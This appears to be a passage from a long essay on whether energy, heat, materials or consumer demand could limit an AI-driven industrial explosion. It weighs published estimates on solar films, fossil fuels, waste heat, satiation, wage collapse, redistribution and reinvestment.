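Nobody makes these panels on a large scale. The best laboratory cells with two perovskite layers are 28 percent efficient, and Binder assumes about 25 percent for mass-produced film that must last a year outdoors. A catalyst in the batteries has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. No factories of the kind Binder describes exist, and he used Claude to estimate how large they would be.

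Shorter lifetimes for the film and batteries would do little harm. If the film lasted three months instead of a year, replacing it would take only about 2 percent of the system's output. Replacing all the batteries every three weeks would take about 10 percent. It would be worse if robots could not make the film quickly and with few defects.

Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which are both used in the perovskite, would run out before the system reached 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from today's energy supply. But seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder expects that engineers could design panels without caesium.

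*The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) concludes that humanity will probably have to use less energy and fewer materials. Sunlight is so spread out that matching a one-gigawatt power station takes 10 to 100 square kilometres of solar panels, and the equipment uses up metals that people rarely recover.

The recycling figures from Halloy and colleagues are a problem for equipment that lasts one year. At 1,000 terawatts, Binder's system would contain 884 million tonnes of copper. If its owners replaced the equipment every year and recycled only 24 percent of the copper, the European Union's current rate, they would need about 670 million tonnes of new copper a year, roughly 30 times what mines now produce. Robots might recover nearly all of the copper, and once growth slowed, switching to longer-lasting equipment would make sense. Halloy and colleagues want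 a society that could last thousands of years, so their argument bears more on how large an economy can stay than on how fast it can grow at first.

### Oil, coal, gas and nuclear power

Fossil fuels would allow faster growth than today's solar panels, but not for long. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate that the remaining resources of coal, oil, gas and uranium hold about 644,000 exajoules, 90 percent of it in coal. That would cover today's total energy use for about 1,000 years. If energy use grew at Binder's maximum rate of 1.15 a year, these resources would last about six years, and oil would run out in less than five.

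Growth in energy use would harm the climate long before coal ran out. Energy use now emits 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If it doubled six times at a growth rate of 1.15 per year, with today's mix of fuels, it would emit about 2,000 billion tonnes in three and a half years. Climate scientists' central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so this would add about 0.9°C. A seventh doubling would add about another 0.9°C in seven months.

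Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to a standard model of the economy and climate and assume that climate policy stays weak. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, it adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100. If it resembles a new industrial revolution, it adds 0.8°C, for a total of 4.2°C. Even in the second case, growth per person reaches only 4.1 percent a year, so these figures are little help in predicting the warming from an industrial explosion, where growth would be much faster. The climate damage in the second case cancels about a quarter of AI's economic benefit, but only about 1 percent if governments set the best carbon tax. A much richer economy could easily afford to avoid most of the damage if governments required it.

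Nuclear power emits almost no carbon dioxide, but reactors take a long time to build. If a reactor takes five years and the economy doubles every 14 months, the economy will be about 20 times as large by the time the reactor opens. Robots might build small reactors much faster, though safety rules could still cause delays. Conventional reactors would also use up the world's uranium in about nine years if they supplied all of today's energy. Breeder reactors, which turn the most common form of uranium into fuel, could make the uranium last many times longer. Fusion would have almost unlimited fuel if engineers ever got it to work commercially.

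### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. The planet absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight. Human energy use would reach one percent of that, about 1,200 terawatts, after six doublings, a 64-fold increase from today.

An extra 1 percent comes to 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the present heating effect of human-added greenhouse gases as 2.7 watts per square metre, and that of waste heat as only 0.04. Six doublings of waste heat would therefore add nearly as much heating as those gases do now.

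The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 1 percent more heat raises the temperature by a quarter of a percent, or 0.7°C for a surface at 288 kelvin. The real warming would probably be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

Solar panels heat the planet only if they absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power adds at most about 0.3 times as much heat as the same amount of power from fuels or nuclear reactions. But they count all the light a panel absorbs as useful power, while a real panel turns only about a quarter of it into electricity. In average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, a panel that reflects 10 percent of the light and covers desert sand that reflects 35 percent adds 50 watts of heat per square metre and delivers 40 watts of electricity. That is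 1.25 units of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear plant. On dark ground or at sea, solar panels would add very little heat.

Land also limits solar power. Binder's panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the world's land, including every farm, forest and city. The table compares this ceiling with the effects of waste heat. The heat rows are for energy that comes entirely from fuels or nuclear reactions, and the last two warming levels are the ones Balbi and Lingam use.

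| Level reached | Terawatts | Doublings from today | Time at 2025's growth rate | Time if energy doubles every 14 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight | 1,200 | 6 | 250 years | 7 years |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 8.3 | 340 years | 10 years |
| 6°C of warming, which could destroy many ecosystems | 10,000 | 9 | 370 years | 11 years |
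| 42°C of warming, when the Earth could start losing its oceans | 91,000 | 12.2 | 500 years | 14 years |

### Could AI boil the oceans in 67 years?

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth driven by AI could bring the Earth's surface to 100°C within 67 years. They use the formula

t = k/r

where r is the growth rate of energy use and k is the natural logarithm of how many times it has to multiply. To boil water at the surface, energy use would have to grow about 22,000-fold, so k is 10. They set r at 0.15 a year, the recent growth rate of data centres, which gives 67 years.

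Nachtrieb and Smith's arithmetic is right, but they apply the growth rate of data centres to all the energy the world uses. Data centres used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If their consumption grew by 15 percent a year and everything else stayed constant, reaching the same level would take about 107 years. A starting point 400 times smaller adds only 40 years, which supports their broader point that even huge differences in resources add little time under exponential growth.

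The assumption that growth stays constant for that long is much weaker. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list several things that could slow growth, including higher electricity prices and more efficient computing. Energy use can also grow more slowly than the economy. According to the Energy Institute, the world economy has grown 14-fold in the past 75 years while energy demand has grown sixfold. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) describes ten scenarios for the next thousand years, in some of which civilisation uses less energy than it does today.

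Waste heat would cause people serious trouble long before it caused boiling, so boiling is also the wrong limit to plan for. At 15 percent annual growth, waste heat would reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight in about 27 years. An automated economy could grow much faster than that. Even at Binder's lower rate of 0.48, its energy use would reach Nachtrieb and Smith's boiling point in 21 years.

### Pace first, level later

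Energy could limit the pace of an industrial explosion in its first decade, particularly if governments restrict fossil fuels and solar panels remain much as they are now. Even then, ignoring construction delays, the economy could double every 17 months, which is many times faster than today. If Binder's thin panels work, energy supply could double within weeks, and other industries would limit growth instead.

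The limit on the level of energy use is firmer, because better panels can't increase the sunlight that reaches the Earth and no technology can stop used energy from turning into heat. Energy use on Earth can double only about six to nine times before it causes serious warming or land runs short. The economy could grow further by getting more value from each unit of energy, or by moving energy-intensive work such as computing into space, where it would not heat the Earth. SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch AI data centres into orbit. The Sun's total output is about 44 doublings above today's energy use, but most of the machines needed to capture it would have to be far from Earth.

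## Could growth stop because people do not want or cannot afford more?

Even with plenty of energy, a company has little reason to build another car factory if nobody will buy the cars. People might not buy them because they already have all they want, have lost their wages, or would rather spend their money on things that only other people can provide. The remedy depends on the cause. Giving everyone cash, for example, would help people without wages, but it would not lead someone who wants only two cars to buy a third.

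### Could people have enough?

Satiation is the point at which people no longer want more of a good, even at a very low price. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks we are closer to it than most people appreciate. In Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth*, he doubts forecasts of 30 percent annual growth, which would make the world 1,000 times richer in a generation. In a discussion with readers there, he argues that living standards have an effective ceiling, which people reach once their material needs are fully met.

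Lee compares someone who makes $500,000 a year with someone who makes $5 million. The richer person may have better art, a summer home with a better view and the use of a private jet, but in most ways the two live about the same. Much of the extra money goes toward living near other rich people, which factories cannot produce more of.

Josh You, one of the readers, replied that this argument is about how high output can get, not how fast it can grow. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Lee's own figures imply a similar multiple, since $500,000 a year for a household of three or four is about $140,000 per person, and the world now produces about $15,000 per person.

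The United States is much closer to the ceiling. It produces about $90,000 per person, and American households are smaller, so $500,000 per household would take a little more than twice today's output. At 30 percent growth, Americans would reach that level in about three years and the world as a whole in about nine. Lee's argument is a good reason to doubt a thousandfold increase, but it is consistent with several years of explosive growth, provided people in poor countries can buy the goods.

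People also tend to misjudge how much of something they will want. In 1800, lighting a home cost a day's wage, and by the 1990s the price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas uses this as an example of satiation, because nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light. But one of his readers looked up the figures and found that each person now uses about 13,000 times as much. If both numbers are right, people spend about a third as much on light as they did in 1800.

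New products can also raise the limit on how well off people can become. Phil Trammell, an economist interviewed by Epoch AI, imagines an economy like that of the Mongol Golden Horde in which the only good is horses. People can ride them, drink their milk and use their skins. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would make someone as well off as a middle-class American today. An economist in that society might have predicted that people would eventually stop wanting more, which would have been true of horses but not of the products invented later.

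But new wants don't necessarily increase demand for steel. A pill that added 20 healthy years to life might be worth more to a buyer than ten cars, and one small factory might make enough for everybody. Spending could then keep rising long after people stopped wanting more heavy goods.

### Who buys the output if wages collapse?

Aggregate demand is total spending on what an economy produces, including consumption, business investment and government purchases. To show how automation could reduce it, Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. The workers spend everything they earn, while each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

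Fishermen replaced by self-operating nets move to the coconut groves, and cheaper fish may leave them better off. Then machines take over the coconut harvest as well, and the workers earn nothing. The only buyers left are the owners, who together want only 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, so most of them stand idle.

Imas turns this into a model with numbers. Workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend only 20 cents. On average, people therefore spend 62 cents of each extra dollar:

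0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62

People also spend a baseline of 38 units, whatever their income. That spending becomes income for others, who spend 62 percent of it, and so on. Total spending is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100.

Now AI cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, so people spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people want little more than they already have, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output drops to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before. The table shows how the result changes with other values.

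| Workers' share of income | Output if baseline spending is 40 | If it is 60 | If it is 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 percent | 105 | 158 | 211 |
| 40 percent | 77 | 115 | 154 |
| 20 percent | 61 | 91 | 121 |
| 5 percent | 52 | 78 | 105 |

If cheaper goods led people to double their baseline spending, output would not fall even if wages almost disappeared. Imas doubts that output will fall across the whole economy, partly because he thinks the workers' share of income would have to fall a long way first. In the first column, though, output drops below 100 as soon as the share falls below 57 percent. By the official measure, American workers' share has fallen since 2000 by more than the drop needed to reach that point, although economists dispute how much of the fall comes from changes in accounting. The American economy kept growing, so this version of the model must leave out something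 important.

### What happens to the owners' savings

The model leaves out investment. When an owner saves a dollar, a company can borrow it to buy a machine, and the machine's maker gets the dollar. If people want to save more than companies want to borrow, interest rates fall until borrowing becomes attractive. This can fail if rates would have to fall below zero, because savers can hold cash instead.

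Imas therefore adds investment in a second example, where it starts at 15 percent of output. After wages collapse, investment would have to rise above 50 percent to keep output at 100, which Imas considers unrealistic unless companies find many more profitable things to build. If investment stays near 15 percent, output falls to about 37.

But Binder describes an economy that puts half its output into new machines, and a robot that pays for itself within weeks would be very profitable to build. The high saving that causes a slump in Imas's model would fund an industrial explosion in Binder's. Imas largely accepts this. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that output would shrink only if owners reached a hard limit on consumption and their savings didn't become investment either. When he sent his essay to Trammell, Trammell objected that these conditions were very implausible,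 and Imas answered that this was the point of the essay.

### A slump that central banks could prevent

A smaller amount of automation could still cause a recession. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a working paper by Fornaro and Wolf (2026), models an economy where workers spend all their wages and rich owners save partly because they like being wealthy. In the model, AI raises the share of tasks that machines do from 40 to 43 percent, which would eventually raise output by 10 percent if everyone who wanted a job had one.

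If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output falls by 7 percent. Workers spend exactly what they earn, so the owners' income must equal the owners' consumption plus investment. At a fixed interest rate, neither that consumption nor investment changes in the long run, so the owners' income stays the same. That income used to be 40 percent of output and is now 43 percent, so output must shrink to 40/43 of its old level. The whole loss falls on workers, whose consumption drops by about 12 percent.

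Each company still gains by automating, because it cuts its own costs and barely affects total demand. But when all companies automate, total demand falls and they lose customers. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity.

If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same automation causes a boom. Companies invest first, and workers' consumption falls before rising above its old level. In the early years, the central bank has to accept higher prices, because full employment requires lower real wages and employers rarely cut pay. Another difficulty is that weak spending by workers may later push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would lower companies' costs and support workers' incomes.

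They say they are not predicting a slump. If AI also raised long-run growth, owners and companies would have reason to spend more right away. Their result is a good argument against assuming that an economy will sell everything it can produce, but it depends on the central bank doing nothing for years while unemployment rises.

Economists began studying this problem fairly late. Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, noted that almost no growth models with AI allowed for weak demand. They built one that did, to explain why wages and productivity were growing so slowly despite progress in AI.

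### When people save too little

Automation could also shrink an economy in which companies sell everything they make. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which this happens because people save too little. The model's economy produces corn, which stands for everything machines and software can make, and prayers, which stand for services that need people. People work when young and live on their savings when old.

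Software that lasts longer is good for programmers at first, because their work keeps its value. But as old code accumulates, companies need fewer people to write new code. Programmers move into services, where they push down everyone's pay. Young people with lower wages save less, and since their savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings, the stock of capital shrinks.

In one simulation, people save a small part of their wages and the share of code that survives from one generation to the next rises from zero to 70 percent. National income first rises by 7.8 percent and later falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. Capital falls by 65 percent and wages by 25 percent. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

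Each period in this model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to notice that capital was shrinking. The model is also hard to combine with a collapse in demand, because in the model people save too little, while demand collapses when people save more than companies will invest.

### What redistribution would take

Imas's preferred remedy for both problems is a government fund that would own shares in companies and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does. People would have money to spend, and the fund would keep investing. Imas would forbid people to sell their stakes, because some would sell in an emergency or to a swindler and end up with neither wages nor capital.

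In his first example, where nobody invests, the government would have to move about 52 percent of national income from owners to workers to restore output to 100. If owners invested heavily, it could prevent a slump by moving much less, though workers without wages would still need something to live on.

A law that topped up low incomes could help people as soon as it took effect, while a new investment fund might take years to pay much. If AI were only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaced, the savings would be too small to compensate everyone who lost a job. Trammell tells Patel that this is possible but unlikely to last, because technology that could replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow very fast.

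### When people want other people

Some people who can afford what machines make may still not want it. Lee argued in 2024 that many people value services because another person provides them. Imas develops this idea in *What will be scarce?*. He expects AI to make manufactured goods cheap and people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, therapy, live performance and hospitality. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its work and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas.

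Imas bases his forecast on what happened to farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food got cheaper and people got richer, but they did not want to eat much more, so they spent the extra money on other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of such shifts between industries, and price changes about a quarter.

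He also ran experiments in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-generated print by 21 percent. This suggests that people see anything an AI makes as easy to copy, but we can infer little from these bids about what people would pay for a human nurse or tax adviser.

In a comment on the essay, Trammell says he thinks Imas puts too much weight on how the rich spend their money today. He points out that the rich have probably always spent more than the poor on human performers. We are now hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, but we spend almost none of our income on performers, because inventors kept giving us other things to buy. AI would speed up invention, so the same could happen again.

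This objection is stronger for singers than for doctors and teachers, who do account for a lot of spending. But people pay doctors mainly to get better, and we don't know how much they would pay for a human doctor once a machine could treat them equally well. Imas suggests finding out by asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a person doing each task.

### Why GDP could crawl while factories multiply

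If people spend most of their money on each other's services, measured growth could be slow even while physical output rose rapidly. Statisticians can't add tonnes of steel to hours of therapy, so they calculate real GDP growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. A product that gets very cheap may soon have little weight, even if people buy much more of it.

Suppose people spend half their money on goods and half on human services. The output of goods doubles every year, but the number of service hours stays fixed because the population does. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, we get the following:

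| Year | Goods produced | Share of spending on goods | Real GDP | GDP growth over the next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50 percent | 1 | 33 percent |
| 1 | 2 | 33 percent | 1.33 | 20 percent |
| 2 | 4 | 20 percent | 1.60 | 11 percent |
| 4 | 16 | 6 percent | 1.88 | 3 percent |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 percent | 2.00 | 0.05 percent |

By the tenth year, the economy makes about a thousand times as many goods, but GDP has only doubled and has almost stopped growing, which is an extreme form of cost disease. Someone who looked only at GDP would see stagnation during the fastest industrial growth in history. Binder measures physical output partly for this reason, since military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built.

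New products or investment could keep the share of spending on goods from falling so far. If owners kept buying machines to build more machines, machinery would remain a large part of spending and GDP would grow quickly too. The combination in the table therefore requires factories to double their output every year for consumers who value the extra goods less and less, and it is hard to see why anyone would keep building factories under those conditions.

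### Does growth need consumers at all?

An economy can grow for a while by investing, but Mao argues in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* that such growth has never lasted. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had periods of rapid growth driven by investment and government spending, and all of those periods ended.

Part of the explanation is that none of these countries could manufacture workers, a limit that robots would remove. But China also built many apartments that nobody wanted to live in, and a country with robots could overbuild much faster.

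In his series of posts, Binder estimates how much of its output an automated economy would choose to reinvest. He uses a standard formula for the growth rate:

g = (λ − ρ)/η

Here λ is the maximum growth rate, reached when everything is reinvested, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If η is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them, and if η is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2.

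In Binder's example, the doubling time is about 2.2 years if plants stop for maintenance and 1.2 years if they never stop. People consume between 40 and 46 percent of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. The table below uses a ρ of 0.1, which roughly reproduces these figures when η is 1.5, and extends the calculation to people much closer to satiation.

| η | Doubling time if plants stop for maintenance | If they never stop |
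| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 1.5 | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 7 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 14 years | 8 years |

Satiation slows growth in this formula because people have less reason to build factories for goods they will hardly value. Even in the bottom row, where doubling consumption makes another dollar worth only a thousandth as much, the economy grows by 5 to 9 percent a year. Fear of a catastrophe would also slow growth, by giving people a reason to consume now. If that fear raised ρ to 0.3, with η at 1.5, the doubling time with maintenance stops would be 3.6 years.

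The formula treats the economy as if one planner chose for everybody. In practice, the owners of the machines would decide, and some of them might never feel they had enough. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg keeps most of his wealth in Meta's shares and lets the company build data centres, instead of taking the money out and spending it. Trammell adds that such people save more, so they should end up with most of the wealth.

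This could happen quickly in an economy with high returns. Suppose capital earns 60 percent a year, and one group owns 1 percent of it and reinvests all its returns. Everyone else reinvests half, so their capital grows at 30 percent a year. With continuous compounding, the first group would own half of all capital after about 15 years. Imas replies that returns would fall if most people were satiated, and that rich owners would then spend more and invest less.

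### Arms races

Binder expects competition between companies, as well as between countries, to keep reinvestment high.

Competition between companies is weaker evidence that growth will continue than it seems. Two carmakers may both double their factories because each fears losing customers to the other, but if the public doesn't want twice as many cars, at least one will lose money and stop expanding. The big cloud companies are competing in this way, and they also need customers eventually.

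Governments can keep wanting more even when consumers do not. An army can want more drones simply because a rival army has more, and that demand continues as long as the rival keeps building.

Critics can fairly object that this is an arms race, not what people usually mean by economic growth. GDP includes weapons, so the growth would count, but it might do nothing for living standards. Such growth also requires particular political conditions. The United States spent about 40 percent of its output on the Second World War at the peak, cut military spending sharply as soon as the war ended, and now spends about 3 percent.

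Still, a few years of rivalry could be enough to transform the economy. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. After four years, it would produce more than five times as much, and the factories would remain if the rivals then made peace. Those factories could make houses and medical equipment for the billions of people who are far from satiated, if someone gave those people the means to buy them.
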